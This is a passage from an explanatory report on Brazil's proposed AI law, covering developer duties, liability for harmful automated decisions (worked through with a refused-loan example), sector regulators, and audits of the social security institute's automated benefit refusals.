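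A general-purpose system, such as a large language model, can perform many tasks, so its developer cannot know in advance whether a customer will use it for something high risk. Article 29 requires these developers to carry out the preliminary assessment and consider the uses they can reasonably expect and whether the system poses a systemic risk, meaning a significant impact on fundamental rights.

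If it does, Article 30 requires the developer to do the following before a commercial release:

- describe the model and document its tests and any risks that remain;
- use only data that it collected and processed lawfully, and publish a summary of the training data;
- design the system to limit its use of energy and resources;
- write technical documentation and instructions that other companies can understand.

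These duties also apply to open-source models. The definition of systemic risk has no numerical threshold, so a developer would largely decide for itself whether its model qualified, unless a regulator disagreed.

If the bank built its loan app on a language model accessed over the internet, the model's developer would have to cooperate with the bank on reducing risks for as long as it provided the service, which would help the bank explain its decisions. But with Article 31 removed, developers of generative models without systemic risk would have no specific duty in this part of the bill to reduce the risks they find.

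### Would the rules cost companies too much?

FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais, argues that the lack of a specific AI law creates legal uncertainty, and wants clear rules that encourage innovation without compromising safety and fundamental rights. Companies and their allies in the Senate objected mainly to duplicated work, vague categories and the burden on small firms.

Senator Mecias de Jesus criticised the bill for requiring both the developer and the deployer of a system to produce an impact assessment. *Emenda ao PL 2338/2023*, an amendment by Senator Oliveira, proposed giving the duty only to suppliers and developers. This would be cheaper, but a developer cannot assess uses of its system that it does not see. A hiring program may treat men and women equally across Brazil and still disadvantage women in one company, where most of the managers who supplied the performance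 ratings were men. A better solution is to let the deployer reuse the developer's assessment and add only what is specific to its own use. Article 25 seems to allow this, because it lets companies request each other's information and takes account of each one's role.

The complaint about vagueness is stronger. In a third amendment, published by the Senado Federal, a senator objected that Article 14 lists settings and themes instead of regulating particular applications. Gomes partly addressed this by adding conditions, so that in education, for example, software for administrative support is no longer high risk. But conditions such as "relevant risk" and "essential" services are also vague, and companies would have certainty only when the sector regulators published their lists. Until then, a clinic could not be sure whether appointment software that moves urgent patients to the front counted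 as high risk.

Article 1 lets the SIA create simplified rules for open formats that are not high risk, for innovation and research, and for projects of public interest. None of these categories depends on a company's size, so a small start-up would have to fit one of them or rely on the regulators' power to relax particular duties. Reducing paperwork for small firms is sensible, but a small company's hiring program can be as unfair as a large one's. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025) takes the reasonable position that small and medium-sized firms could have a lighter preliminary assessment but should meet the same standards as other companies once they offer a high-risk system.

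### Or would they let companies off too lightly?

Rights groups object most to self-classification. The coalition wants to make the preliminary assessment compulsory, and argues that this would not affect innovation because the bill already exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. That exemption addresses the concern about laboratories, but companies that release many ordinary programs, such as spelling checkers and stock forecasting tools, would still bear the cost of assessing them.

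Under the voluntary version, regulators could still demand an assessment at any time and reclassify a system if the company got its risk level wrong. But they would have to find the system first, and they would hear about a hiring program only if a rejected applicant complained.

A compromise would be to require the assessment only in the fields that Article 14 lists. A company selling hiring software would have to record why it considered the software high risk or not, while the maker of a spelling checker would not need an assessment. This would add little work, because companies in the listed fields must already decide whether their systems are high risk to know whether the other duties apply.

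The second objection is that the Senate weakened the rules as the bill progressed. A researcher interviewed by Brasil de Fato called the control mechanisms only partly sufficient, because many items had left the high-risk category and many rules had become good practices. Gomes presents the same change as an advantage, writing that the bill now relies much more on regulating after the event and much less on precaution, unlike the European approach.

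Regulating after harm occurs can work when the harm is visible and reversible. If a navigation program sends drivers the wrong way, they notice and complain, and the company fixes it. This approach works less well for automated decisions about individuals, because each person sees only their own refusal and cannot tell whether the program treats a whole group unfairly. The impact assessment is the part of the bill best suited to finding such patterns in advance. Since the Senate text does not name credit scoring as high risk, the bank and its supplier could argue that they do not have to do one.

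## Who pays when an automated decision causes harm?

Under current law, a bank that refuses a loan because of a faulty credit score will usually have to compensate the applicant. Because she is a consumer, she does not have to prove that anyone was careless, and she can claim the same compensation from the credit bureau that supplied the score. Ride-hailing drivers and job applicants do not count as consumers, so they often have a harder case. The AI bill's 2023 text would have entitled them to compensation regardless of fault (strict liability) whenever the system was high risk. The Senate text drops that rule and leaves their claims under the Civil Code, but it would make harm easier to prove.

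Every claim needs an actual loss, a causal link between that loss and what the defendant did, and a legal reason why the defendant should bear it. The reason can be fault, a defect in a service or the risk of an activity. A refused loan does not count as a loss by itself, so the applicant has to show that the refusal was wrongful and caused her a loss.

### The data law

Article 42 of the LGPD requires a controller or processor to repair any harm it causes by processing personal data in breach of data protection law. This covers financial and moral damage, to one person or to a group. Controllers directly involved in the processing are jointly liable, so the victim can collect the whole sum from any of them. A processor shares that liability only if it broke data protection law or ignored the controller's lawful instructions. Whoever pays can recover from the others according to their part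 in the harm.

Under Article 43, a company avoids liability only if it proves that it did not carry out the processing, that it did not break data protection law, or that the harm was exclusively the fault of the victim or a third party. Under Article 44, processing is irregular if it breaks the law or fails to provide the security that people can expect, given its risks and the techniques available at the time. Article 45 leaves consumer cases to consumer law.

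Scholars disagree about whether the LGPD imposes strict or fault-based liability. Those who favour strict liability note that the defences in Article 43 closely follow those in the Consumer Defence Code, where liability is strict, and do not include a lack of fault. Those who favour fault reply that the LGPD omits the Code's phrase "regardless of fault". They add that a company can escape liability by proving that it obeyed the law, and that the LGPD's many duties of care would make little sense if a careful company had to pay anyway.

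The dispute over whether the LGPD imposes strict or fault-based liability matters less than its prominence suggests, because Article 43 already makes the company prove that it complied. The two readings differ mainly when a careful company still breaks a rule. Suppose a shop reports a false debt to a credit bureau, which checks it properly and finds nothing wrong. The LGPD requires accurate data, so on the strict reading the bureau has broken the law and must pay. On the fault reading, it can argue that it took reasonable care. The strict reading fits Article 43 better, but a judge could defend either.

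### Consumer law and the Civil Code

Article 14 of the Consumer Defence Code makes a service provider liable for defects "regardless of fault". A service is defective if it lacks the safety that a consumer can reasonably expect. The provider avoids liability only by proving that there was no defect or that the consumer or a third party was solely at fault. If several companies caused the harm, Articles 7 and 25 make them jointly liable. Article 17 extends this protection to every victim of a defective service, including people who have no contract with the provider.

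For credit decisions, Article 16 of the Positive Credit Registry law also makes the database, the source of the information and the lender that consulted it strictly and jointly liable for harm to a registered person. The Superior Court of Justice applied that article to credit scoring in 2014.

If neither consumer law nor the LGPD helps, the victim relies on the Civil Code's general rule in Articles 186 and 927, which requires proof of negligence, recklessness or intent. The sole paragraph of Article 927 makes liability strict when the defendant's normal activity, by its nature, creates a risk to other people's rights.

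This exception is unusually broad. *A Ruina Estrutural da Responsabilidade Civil no PL 04* (Froes, 2026), a critical article on the website of the Minas Gerais industry federation, describes it as an open clause that departs from the model of other countries. A paper on the Senado Federal website treats the clause as one of only two important changes that the 2002 Code made to liability law. According to that paper, professors now teach the subject from scholarship and court decisions instead of the Code.

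The clause does not list risky activities, so a judge has to decide whether using software to rank job applicants or block drivers is one of them. A driver would argue that automated blocking at scale is bound to harm some innocent people. The platform would reply that every business sometimes ends contracts by mistake, and that the clause was meant for activities such as handling explosives.

| Rule in force | Whom it protects | Must the victim prove fault? | If several parties caused the harm |
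|---|---|---|---|
| LGPD, Articles 42 to 45 | People harmed by unlawful use of personal data | Disputed, but the company must prove that it complied | Joint liability, with limits for processors |
| Consumer Defence Code, Article 14 | Consumers and other victims of a defective service | No | Joint liability |
| Law 12.414, Article 16 | People registered in a payment database | No | Joint liability of database, source and lender |
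| Civil Code, Articles 186 and 927 | Everyone else | Yes, unless the activity is risky by nature | Joint liability (Article 942) |
| Constitution, Article 37, § 6 | People harmed by public bodies or private firms that run public services | No | The body pays and can recover from an official at fault |

### What the AI bill would change

Congress has considered four answers. The archived PL 21/2020 would have directed lawmakers to base AI liability on fault unless a statute provided otherwise. PL 5.051, a 2019 Senate bill, is also archived. According to Gomes (2024), in *Parecer*, it treated AI as an aid to human decisions and placed liability on the system's supervisor. Victims would have had a clear defendant, but perhaps the wrong one. If "supervisor" meant an employee, a clerk who confirmed the program's refusals could have been liable for a model that somebody else built.

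The 2023 text published by the Senado Federal set its own liability rules. Article 27 required suppliers and operators, its terms for developers and users of AI, to repair harm in full, however autonomous the system was. They would be strictly liable (*respondem objetivamente*) for harm from high-risk and excessive-risk systems. For all other systems, the court would presume fault and reverse the burden of proof, so the supplier or operator would have to show that it had been careful.

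Article 28 of the 2023 text allowed few defences. A company could prove that it had not put the system into circulation, used it or profited from it. It could also prove that the harm came exclusively from the victim, a third party or an outside event beyond its control. Unlike the Consumer Defence Code, the article did not let a company avoid liability by proving that its service had no defect. Article 29 kept consumer cases under the Code.

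The Senate text abandons this system. Under Article 35, harm in consumer relations "remains subject" (*permanece sujeita*) to the rules of the Consumer Defence Code. Harm from AI systems that developers, distributors and deployers use likewise remains subject to the Civil Code and special legislation under Article 36. Judges must choose the applicable regime under that article's sole paragraph by considering the AI system's autonomy and level of risk, the nature of the parties, and whether the law already has a liability regime for those parties. Article 39 preserves the rules in other statutes.

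The main novelty is Article 37 of the Senate text, which provides that the judge "shall reverse" (*inverterá*) the burden of proof if the victim is at a disadvantage (*hipossuficiente*), usually in money, knowledge or access to evidence, or if the way the AI system works makes it excessively burdensome for the victim to prove the requirements of liability. Judges already have similar powers, but these are mostly discretionary, whereas Article 37 would make reversal mandatory in these cases. Article 42 of the LGPD and Article 6 of the Consumer Defence Code allow reversal in data protection and consumer cases, and Article 373 of the Code of Civil Procedure lets a judge reassign the burden in any civil case where proof is excessively difficult.

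The 2023 text presumed fault and reversed the burden of proof only for systems that were not high risk. A victim of a high-risk system did not need to prove fault but, on a literal reading of the text, still had to prove that the system caused the harm. The Senate text is more favorable to victims on that point.

### The refused loan, step by step

Suppose the applicant had paid a R$20,000 deposit on a flat, which she would forfeit if she could not finance the rest. Her bank refused the loan because a credit bureau scored her at 540, below the bank's cut-off of 600. The bureau had used a software vendor's model. The vendor's training data wrongly labelled people as defaulters if they had renegotiated their debts and then repaid them, so the model marked down anyone who had renegotiated. She had renegotiated a card debt and paid it off. She lost the flat and the deposit.

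Her own file is accurate, so the right to correct her data does not help. A claim under the LGPD is also harder because the wrong records concern other people, and the bureau could say that it handled her data lawfully. Her best reply is that the score is itself information about her and is inaccurate. Consumer law gives her a simpler route, since a score that treats a repaid debt as a default is arguably defective wherever the error came from.

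Her strongest claims are against the bank and the bureau, under Article 14 of the Consumer Defence Code and, if the score drew on a payment database in which she is registered, Article 16 of Law 12.414. The bank could blame the bureau, but it chose to rely on the score, and Brazilian courts seldom excuse a bank from liability for a risk that is part of its own business. The Superior Court of Justice has taken this approach to bank fraud, for example.

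The vendor is harder to hold liable. If it runs the model for the bureau as a processor, it is liable under the LGPD if it broke data law. If it only sold the finished model, the person harmed could still sue it as part of the chain that supplied a defective service, or under the Civil Code for failing to check its training data. She does not need to, because the bank and the bureau each owe her the full amount.

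She must prove that the score led to the refusal, that the refusal led to the loss of the deposit, and that the loss came to R$20,000. Under Article 14, the companies must prove that the score had no defect. The causal link is the difficult part because the court would need to know what score a correct model would have given her.

If the vendor corrected the training data and the new model scored her 630, she would have passed the cut-off and her claim would be strong. If it scored her 585, the bank would have refused her anyway, so the error did not cause her loss. If it scored her 605, but the bank approves only 70% of applicants with that score after further checks, she lost a 70% chance of a loan. Brazilian courts can compensate for the loss of a serious chance. In 2005 the Superior Court of Justice awarded a quiz show contestant a quarter of the R$500,000 she had missed, because the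 final question had four options and no correct answer. By the same logic, the applicant could receive R$14,000.

Suppose the court orders the bank to pay the whole R$20,000, and a later recourse action attributes 10% of the harm to the bank, 20% to the bureau and 70% to the vendor. Without special contract terms, the bank would bear R$2,000, the bureau R$4,000 and the vendor R$14,000. But the contract between the vendor and the bureau may cap the vendor's liability at R$5,000. If the bank then recovers R$18,000 from the bureau, the bureau gets only R$5,000 back from the vendor and bears the remaining R$13,000.

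Such caps can be valid between companies but do not bind the applicant. Articles 25 and 51 of the Consumer Defence Code prohibit clauses that remove or weaken a supplier's duty to compensate consumers, so a waiver in the app's terms of use would not protect the bank either. The companies must also settle their recourse claims among themselves without delaying her case.

A claimant may be unable to prove what went wrong. The bank knows its cut-off and the bureau knows the score, but the vendor may be the only one that knows what was in the training data. By the time of the lawsuit, the vendor may have replaced the model and deleted the old version. Reversing the burden of proof helps because the companies lose if they were responsible for providing the missing evidence. It also gives them a reason to keep old versions.

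Cost is another obstacle. R$20,000 is low enough for Brazil's small-claims courts, where she could sue without a lawyer. But these courts do not take cases that need complex expert evidence, and retraining a credit model to recalculate one score would probably count as complex. She might have to choose between a cheap lawsuit with little technical evidence and an ordinary one that could cost more than she would recover. If the judge reversed the burden of proof early, the companies would have to produce the analysis, and a small-claims lawsuit might be enough.

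Her last problem is recovering the deposit, and no rule on AI solves it. Article 403 of the Civil Code limits compensation to losses that follow directly and immediately from the wrong. The bank could argue that she lost the deposit because she signed a contract before securing the money. She would have a better answer if the bank had told her that approval was likely, or if she could show that it knew about the deposit. Changing who must prove the facts does not settle this dispute, because it is about how far responsibility extends.

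The same case would look like this under the three regimes:

| Question | Law in force | 2023 text (replaced) | Senate text (passed by the Senate only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes compensation? | Bank and bureau; vendor arguably | Bank, bureau and vendor | As in the law in force |
| Must she prove fault? | No | No; credit scoring was also on the high-risk list | No |
| Can the companies escape by proving that the score had no defect? | Yes | Yes under consumer law, but not under the bill's own rule | Yes |
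| Who must prove the causal link? | She must, unless the judge chooses to reverse the burden | She must, unless the judge uses consumer law to reverse it | The companies, if she is at a disadvantage or the system is too hard to examine |
| Who bears the risk that the vendor cannot pay? | Bank and bureau | Bank and bureau, under consumer law | Bank and bureau |

The bill would therefore change little for the loan applicant beyond the burden of proof. The differences are larger for a job applicant. If a hiring program made the same kind of error today and a candidate lost R$20,000 in wages, he would have to prove fault or persuade a judge that automated hiring is risky by nature, unless he could rely on the LGPD. The 2023 text classified hiring systems as high risk, so the employer and the developer would have been strictly liable. The Senate text still classifies hiring as high risk, and Article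 36 requires the judge to consider that, but not to impose strict liability.

The 2023 text also had a drawback for him. It made each company strictly liable "to the extent of its participation" (*na medida de sua participação*) in the harm. If that meant each company owed only its own share, and the developer was 70% responsible but bankrupt, he could have recovered only R$6,000 from the employer. Joint liability would have put the risk of the developer's bankruptcy on the employer, who chose the developer.

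### Is the Senate text a step backwards?

Caitlin Mulholland, a law professor at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro, argues in *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso* (2026) that the Senate's liability chapter is a retreat. In her view, it mostly "says the obvious", since consumer law and the Civil Code would apply to AI without it. She identifies three problems that those older laws were not designed to solve.

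One is what she calls algorithmic causation. Classical theories of causation rely on a chain of events that a court can reconstruct, but a generative model draws its output from a probability distribution, and often nobody can explain a particular result. She cites an August 2025 lawsuit against OpenAI in the United States, in which parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged their teenage son's suicide over months of conversations. She proposes that courts presume causation if the victim proves the harm and shows that the defendant's activity created a risk of that kind of harm. Courts could use statistics to judge whether the link was probable.

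A presumption would help with chatbots, but credit scoring is often an easier case. An ordinary scoring model gives the same score for the same data, so an expert can correct the error, rerun the model and compare the results. The difficulty is getting access to the model, which Article 37 of the Senate text handles reasonably well. A presumption would add more where the harm appears only in aggregate. Mulholland gives the example of a system that systematically refuses loans to people of a certain ethnic origin. Each refusal may look defensible, and no applicant can prove that she would otherwise have been approved, but the pattern can show that the system discriminates.

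Her next objection is that a developer, a trainer of the model, an infrastructure provider and a deployer may all contribute to one harmful result, and the Civil Code's general rules were not designed for that. She prefers the 2023 text's proportional shares. These are sensible for settling accounts between companies, but they are a poor rule for victims, who would have to find out what each company did and collect from all of them. Joint liability followed by recourse, as in the LGPD and consumer law, leads to the same final division without putting this work on the victim.

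Her strongest argument is that liability should prevent harm as well as repair it. If a company knows that it will pay for any harm from a high-risk system, it has a reason to test, document and fix the system first. The Senate text still classifies systems by risk, but that classification no longer determines how companies must compensate victims. Regulators could enforce the high-risk duties instead, though many require only reasonable efforts.

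Mulholland suspects that the change serves companies that oppose stricter liability, and links it to theories of regulatory capture, in which rules that appear to control an industry end up protecting it. She infers this from the rules' content and offers no evidence about who asked for them. Companies may well have preferred the Senate's version, but legislators could also have chosen it to avoid two competing liability systems.

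She also criticizes Article 37 as an incomplete advance. It does not define when proof becomes excessively costly, so results could depend on the judge and on which victims can afford experts. That concern is sound, but she also refers to the "mere possibility" of reversal, when the article requires reversal once its conditions are met and leaves discretion only in deciding whether they are.

The opposing view is that existing Brazilian law is sufficient. Gustavo Tepedino and Rodrigo da Guia Silva, whom Mulholland quotes, argued in 2019 that new questions do not necessarily need new legal solutions. They thought judges could usually find an answer by interpreting existing rules in light of the legal system's values, though legislation is sometimes indispensable. The breadth of existing strict liability, which Froes criticises, supports their view. It covers every consumer, and judges can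 extend it to any activity that is risky by nature, so it is hard to claim that victims have no protection.

General rules also avoid the need to separate AI from other software. If AI had its own liability regime, two applicants refused because of the same mistake could have different rights, depending on whether a trained model or a spreadsheet formula made it. Statutes that describe a technology also tend to become outdated. IAB's *Parecer Inteligência Artificial*, an opinion by the Brazilian lawyers' institute on the July 2024 version of the bill, makes this argument about AI regulation in general and recommends regulating uses through broad principles.

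A case from São Paulo partly supports both sides. A professional voice artist sued an association of shopkeepers, alleging that an advertisement made with Microsoft's Azure software used his voice without permission. The trial judge dismissed the claim because an AI tool had generated the voice. In October 2024 the state appeals court annulled that judgment, holding that using a commercial AI tool does not remove the user's duty of care, and ordered an expert comparison of the voices. Mulholland sees the case as confirming that judges must fill a gap case by case. But the appeals court filled it with general principles and in the victim's favour, as Tepedino and Silva would predict. The case also shows how uncertain the outcome can be for a victim, since the first judge reached the opposite result and the artist still had to prove that the voice was his.

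Existing law is therefore adequate for most consumers, at least when the sum justifies a lawsuit, but less so for workers, job applicants and others who depend on how a judge reads the risk clause. Congress could fix most of this without a separate regime for AI by adding a sentence to Article 36 that makes companies strictly and jointly liable for harm from high-risk systems, and keeping Article 37 as it is. Companies would pay more for errors that no reasonable care could have prevented, but unlike a rejected job applicant, they can insure against those errors or include the cost in their prices.

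The Senate is considering a bill, PL 4/2025, to rewrite the Civil Code, and in 2026 it held hearings on the liability rules. Because Article 36 refers to the Code instead of setting its own rules, any change to the Code's liability rules would apply to AI automatically.

### When the decision-maker is a public body

Article 37, § 6, of the Constitution makes public bodies strictly liable for harm that their agents cause to others. The same rule covers private companies that provide public services, such as electricity distributors. If a welfare agency's program cuts off a benefit by mistake and the recipient loses R$20,000 as a result, she must prove that the error caused her loss, but not that the agency was at fault. The agency cannot avoid liability by arguing that a program made the decision, because it chose to use the program.

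Liability is less clear if the agency failed to act, for example by ignoring a warning that the program was confusing people with similar names. The Superior Court of Justice usually requires proof of fault for omissions, while the Supreme Federal Court applies strict liability if the state had a specific duty to prevent the harm. The victim would do better to base her claim on the decision to stop the benefit, which is an act.

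In 2019 the Supreme Federal Court held that the victim must sue the public body, not the official, but that the state can recover from an official who acted with intent or fault. An automated decision may involve no such official. The state can instead seek to recover from the software supplier, because the 2021 public procurement law makes contractors liable for harm they cause to the administration or to others while carrying out a contract.

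Public banks that compete with private lenders are in a different position. The federal government owns all of Caixa Econômica Federal and part of Banco do Brasil, but consumer law covers their ordinary loans. The woman in the loan example would have the same claim against either bank as against a private one.

The Senate text would not change the constitutional rule, because an ordinary statute cannot. But the logs and published assessments it would require of public bodies could help a victim by showing what the agency knew before the harm occurred.

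### Harm during a regulatory sandbox

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a new product for a limited time under special conditions that a regulator sets. Article 38 of the Senate text keeps participants liable under the applicable law for any harm the experiment causes to third parties. Mulholland welcomes this because it prevents what she calls a zone of irresponsibility.

If a bank tested a new scoring model on real applicants in a regulatory sandbox and an applicant lost money because of an error, she could sue on the same grounds as any other customer. The regulator's permission to run the test would not be a defence to strict liability. In a fault-based case, following the sandbox's conditions could help the bank show it had been careful, but would not be conclusive.

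Current law is similar. The 2021 law on start-ups allows regulators to suspend rules within their own powers for companies in a sandbox. They cannot use it to suspend the Consumer Defence Code or the Civil Code, which are acts of Congress.

A similar rule applies to tests outside a sandbox. Gomes's November 2024 draft exempts research and testing, but not tests in real conditions, which are subject to consumer and data protection law. A bank could therefore try out a model on old, anonymised loan applications without triggering the bill's duties, but it would be answerable for the results if it used the model to decide real people's loans.

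Neither Article 38 nor the start-up law guarantees that a small company will have the money to pay. A regulator could require insurance or a deposit before it admits a company to a sandbox, with the amount in proportion to the number of people in the test and the harm an error could do to them.

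## Which agencies already regulate automated decisions, and where do they overlap?

Brazil has no single AI regulator, but several agencies have rules that cover automated decisions. The rules for courts and doctors specifically address AI, while banks, shops and makers of medical software come under general rules that apply whether or not they use it. Someone whose bank refuses them a loan can complain to the data protection authority (ANPD), the Central Bank and their state's consumer agency, though none of them can make the bank lend. A rejected job applicant has no sector regulator to complain to.

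All the instruments in this table are in force.

| Field | Instrument | Main duty | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | National Justice Council Resolution 615/2025 | Assess and register AI tools; the judge stays responsible | Correction, suspension or withdrawal of the tool |
| Doctors | Federal Council of Medicine Resolution 2.454/2026 | The doctor decides, records the use of AI and tells the patient | From a confidential warning to loss of the licence |
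| Medical software | Anvisa Resolution RDC 657/2022 | Regularise the product with Anvisa before selling it | Fines, seizure, cancellation of the registration |
| Banks | National Monetary Council Resolution 4.949/2021 | Treat customers transparently and diligently | Fines of up to R$2 billion or 0.5% of financial revenue, whichever is greater |
| Elections | Superior Electoral Court Resolution 23.610/2019, as amended | Label campaign content made with AI; no deepfakes | Removal of content, loss of candidacy or office |
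| Consumers | Consumer Defence Code and Decree 2.181/1997 | Inform consumers and avoid abusive practices | Fines, suspension of the service |
| Competition | Law 12.529/2011 | No collusion or abuse of market power | Fines of 0.1% to 20% of turnover in the line of business |
| Social security | INSS Portaria 1.087/2022 | Apply the same criteria as an employee would | None of its own; auditors can order changes |

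### Courts

The National Justice Council (CNJ) oversees the administration and discipline of every Brazilian court except the Supreme Federal Court. CNJ's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) replaced a 2020 resolution that predated the spread of generative AI. It requires courts to assess the risk of each AI tool they build or buy. The Senate text of the AI bill would make this assessment optional for companies. For a high-risk tool, the court must also carry out an algorithmic impact assessment and publish the conclusions. Courts must enter their tools in a national register, and the CNJ publishes a list with each tool's risk level.

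Article 10 bans tools whose results a person cannot review. It also bans tools that profile people to predict crime when the prediction is used as grounds for a judgment, rank people to assess how plausible their claims or testimony are, or recognise emotions from biometric data. The Senate text classifies emotion recognition as high risk rather than banning it.

Judges may use a language model for help but remain fully responsible for the decision. Courts must tell people when they use AI in the services they provide, but Article 33 lets the judge choose whether to mention it in the text of a ruling, so a litigant may never find out. If generative AI helped to draft the ruling, the court's internal system must log that, and an auditor could see the record.

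If a court cannot remove discriminatory bias from a tool, it must stop using the tool. The bar association and public prosecutors can see the impact assessments when there are signs that a tool has violated fundamental rights, and can ask a national committee to consider an audit. Representatives of the bar, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society can speak on that committee, but only the members drawn from the CNJ and the judiciary can vote.

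*Uso da inteligência artificial pelo Poder Judiciário e a legalidade da Resolução* (Spohr and Fontanela, 2025) examines whether the National Council of Justice (CNJ) may regulate AI without a statute. *Resolução n. 615/2025 do Conselho Nacional de Justiça sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2026) describes how the council grew from a disciplinary body into one that also plans and regulates. The Supreme Federal Court accepted this wider role in 2008, when it upheld the CNJ's ban on nepotism because the ban applied the Constitution directly. A challenge to the AI rules is therefore unlikely to succeed as long as they govern how courts behave. The CNJ has less power over software companies, which it can influence mainly through their contracts with courts.

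### Medicine

The Federal Council of Medicine (CFM) regulates doctors. In Resolution 2.454, CFM (2026) allows AI only as support and makes the doctor responsible for every diagnosis and treatment. The doctor must record the use of AI in the patient's file, respect an informed refusal, and must not let a program deliver a diagnosis. Doctors may reject a program's advice without punishment if they follow professional standards, and hospitals should not set targets that override doctors' judgement.

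The resolution took effect in late August 2026, 180 days after its publication. It also covers systems already in use, according to the Brazilian Medical Association (AMB) leaflet *Inteligência artificial na medicina* (2026). Regional medical councils enforce the resolution and can discipline doctors, but they cannot fine the company that wrote the program.

That company answers to Anvisa, the health regulator. Under Resolution RDC 657 of 2022, software intended for diagnosis or treatment is a medical device, so its maker must regularise it with Anvisa before selling it. The resolution excludes software that a hospital uses only for administrative and financial management.

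### Banks, shops and elections

The Central Bank supervises banks under rules set by the National Monetary Council. Resolution 4.949 of 2021 requires banks to deal with customers transparently and diligently, but has no separate rules for automated refusals. The Central Bank takes complaints and uses them in its supervision, but does not settle individual disputes. Other banking rules require lenders to control their credit risk, which protects the bank's solvency more than it protects the applicant.

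For the woman with the refused loan, the local Procon is more practical. Procons are state and municipal consumer agencies that can call a company to a conciliation hearing, at no cost to the consumer, and fine it. Senacon, the consumer secretariat in the Justice Ministry, coordinates them and handles matters of national interest. Both enforce the Consumer Defence Code, which applies whether or not software alone made the decision, so a bank can't avoid them by having an employee click to confirm the refusal.

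The Superior Electoral Court amended its propaganda rules in 2024 to cover AI and revised them again for the 2026 campaign. The rules protect voters from deception but do not address decisions that a program makes about a person.

### What the digital markets bill would add

CADE, the competition authority, reviews mergers and punishes collusion and abuse of market power. It could act, for example, if rival companies used the same program to coordinate prices. It does not handle an individual's complaint about one decision, such as a refusal by one bank among many.

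On 3 December 2026 the Chamber finished voting on PL 4675/25, a government bill on competition in digital markets that now goes to the Senate. According to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*, the bill would create a superintendence inside CADE to prepare cases on companies of "systemic relevance". CADE's tribunal would make the final decisions and could impose special obligations on those companies. The Rio Times' *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill* (2026) names Meta, Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft as companies the bill could cover.

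The bill's main addition is the power to act in advance. Deputies rejected an amendment that would have let CADE designate a company only after a final conviction. They also rejected one that would have limited obligations to those the bill lists, so CADE could probably impose others. These might cover how a marketplace's software ranks or blocks its sellers.

The bill would affect automated decisions indirectly. A shop owner whose products drop to the tenth page of results could benefit from an obligation CADE imposed on the marketplace, but the Chamber's account of the bill mentions no individual right to an explanation or review. The bill would not help the loan applicant unless her dispute concerned competition.

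### The social security institute as decider

The National Social Security Institute (INSS) pays pensions and other benefits, and software now decides a large share of applications. O Popular's *INSS aumenta análise de aposentadorias por robôs e nega benefício* reports that the automated share was 10% in 2021, 17% in 2022 and 23% in 2023. The target for the end of 2025 was 55% of completed applications.

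A person applies online and answers a series of questions. The system compares the answers with the national register of jobs and contributions (CNIS) and other government databases. Machine-learning software groups similar applications into "scenarios". For each scenario, the system follows programmed rules to grant the benefit, refuse it or ask for documents.

The most detailed evidence on how well this works comes from INSS's own auditors, whose *Automação da análise dos requerimentos de benefícios* (2026) covers six types of benefit, including old-age pensions, survivors' pensions and maternity pay. In the first half of 2025, the system decided 543,419 applications for these benefits without an employee's involvement and refused 280,231 of them (51.6%).

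Andrade (2026) reported these figures under the headline *Maioria das aposentadorias já é negada de forma automática* ("Most pensions are now refused automatically"). The figures do not support the headline, because they show that about half of the automatic decisions were refusals but leave out the applications that employees decided.

Because a high refusal rate can reflect ineligible applicants as well as errors, the auditors examined 261 automatic refusals. In 110 of them (42%), the refusal rested on answers that did not match the applicant's own attachments or the CNIS. Some of these people may have been ineligible anyway, but the system had the data to detect the mismatch and could have prompted them with a question before refusing. Of the 261 applicants, 78 filed a new application, and one person filed ten in six months.

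The explanations were worse. Only 20 of the 261 files contained all the required records of how INSS had reached its decision. Some letters refusing a survivor's pension told applicants that their documents did not prove a stable union, although the program does not examine documents. Applicants who were too young for an old-age pension received a standard phrase about constitutional requirements that did not mention their age. None of the sampled files on the special pension for children with congenital Zika syndrome gave a reason for the refusal. The auditors called these failures a significant breach of data protection and access to information rules.

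Automation can also harm people whose applications succeed. The system counts only the contribution periods it accepts as valid, without first prompting the applicant to resolve the others. In 50 of the 60 cases the auditors compared, INSS granted a different pension from the one applicants saw in the online simulation. One applicant expected R$7,501.11 a month and got R$6,506.38 because the system had moved the start date back to a time when only a less generous rule applied. Nobody told the applicant about the change or the option to withdraw.

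The auditors also cite 1,294 requests to revise automatically granted pensions, 89% of which disputed the amount. That percentage is weaker evidence, because people satisfied with their pension rarely ask for a revision.

### Is the program worse than the staff?

The Federal Court of Accounts (TCU), which audits public spending for Congress and is not part of the judiciary, compared manual and automatic refusals. Correio da Manhã (2025) reports that 13.2% of the manual refusals the court checked from 2023 were faulty, against 10.94% of the automatic ones from January to May 2024. The rapporteur, Aroldo Cedraz, said the volume of errors exceeded the maximum acceptable limit, according to Anota Manaus.

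The program made slightly fewer errors than the staff, but the comparison is not quite fair because the periods differ and the system sends its harder cases to employees. If 10.94% of the 280,231 automatic refusals in the first half of 2025 were wrong, about 30,700 people were wrongly refused. The real number could be higher or lower, because the TCU's sample came from an earlier period.

The INSS auditors found that when people's previous benefit had been suspended for fraud, the program refused them on the false ground that they were "receiving another benefit". The program would repeat this mistake in every such case, whereas an employee might make it once.

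INSS had little chance of noticing, because its only performance indicator for automation was the share of applications the system completed. This indicator rewarded speed whether or not the decisions were right. The auditors recommended measuring how often decisions are reversed and how often people reapply.

### Who made INSS act?

At least three bodies have investigated INSS's automated benefit decisions. CGU, the federal comptroller's office, audited the automation in 2023 and found that refusals were rising and that some programmed rules could cause wrongful refusals. The TCU then gave INSS 180 days, until September 2025, to stop granting or refusing benefits without a formal record in its case management system. INSS's internal auditors published a report with 12 recommendations in January 2026.

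The TCU returned to the subject on 10 June 2026 with Ruling 1498/2026. According to Grupo JML's *TCU identifica falhas em sistema de concessão automática de benefícios do INSS* (2026), the TCU concluded that INSS's automatic benefit system favoured speed over giving people the best benefit they were entitled to. It ordered INSS to start paying the undisputed amount and formally notify the person of any unresolved record that could increase it. Brasil 247's *TCU determina que INSS adapte sistema de concessão automática de benefícios* (2026) gives the deadline as 180 days, which is 7 December 2026 if counted from the ruling.

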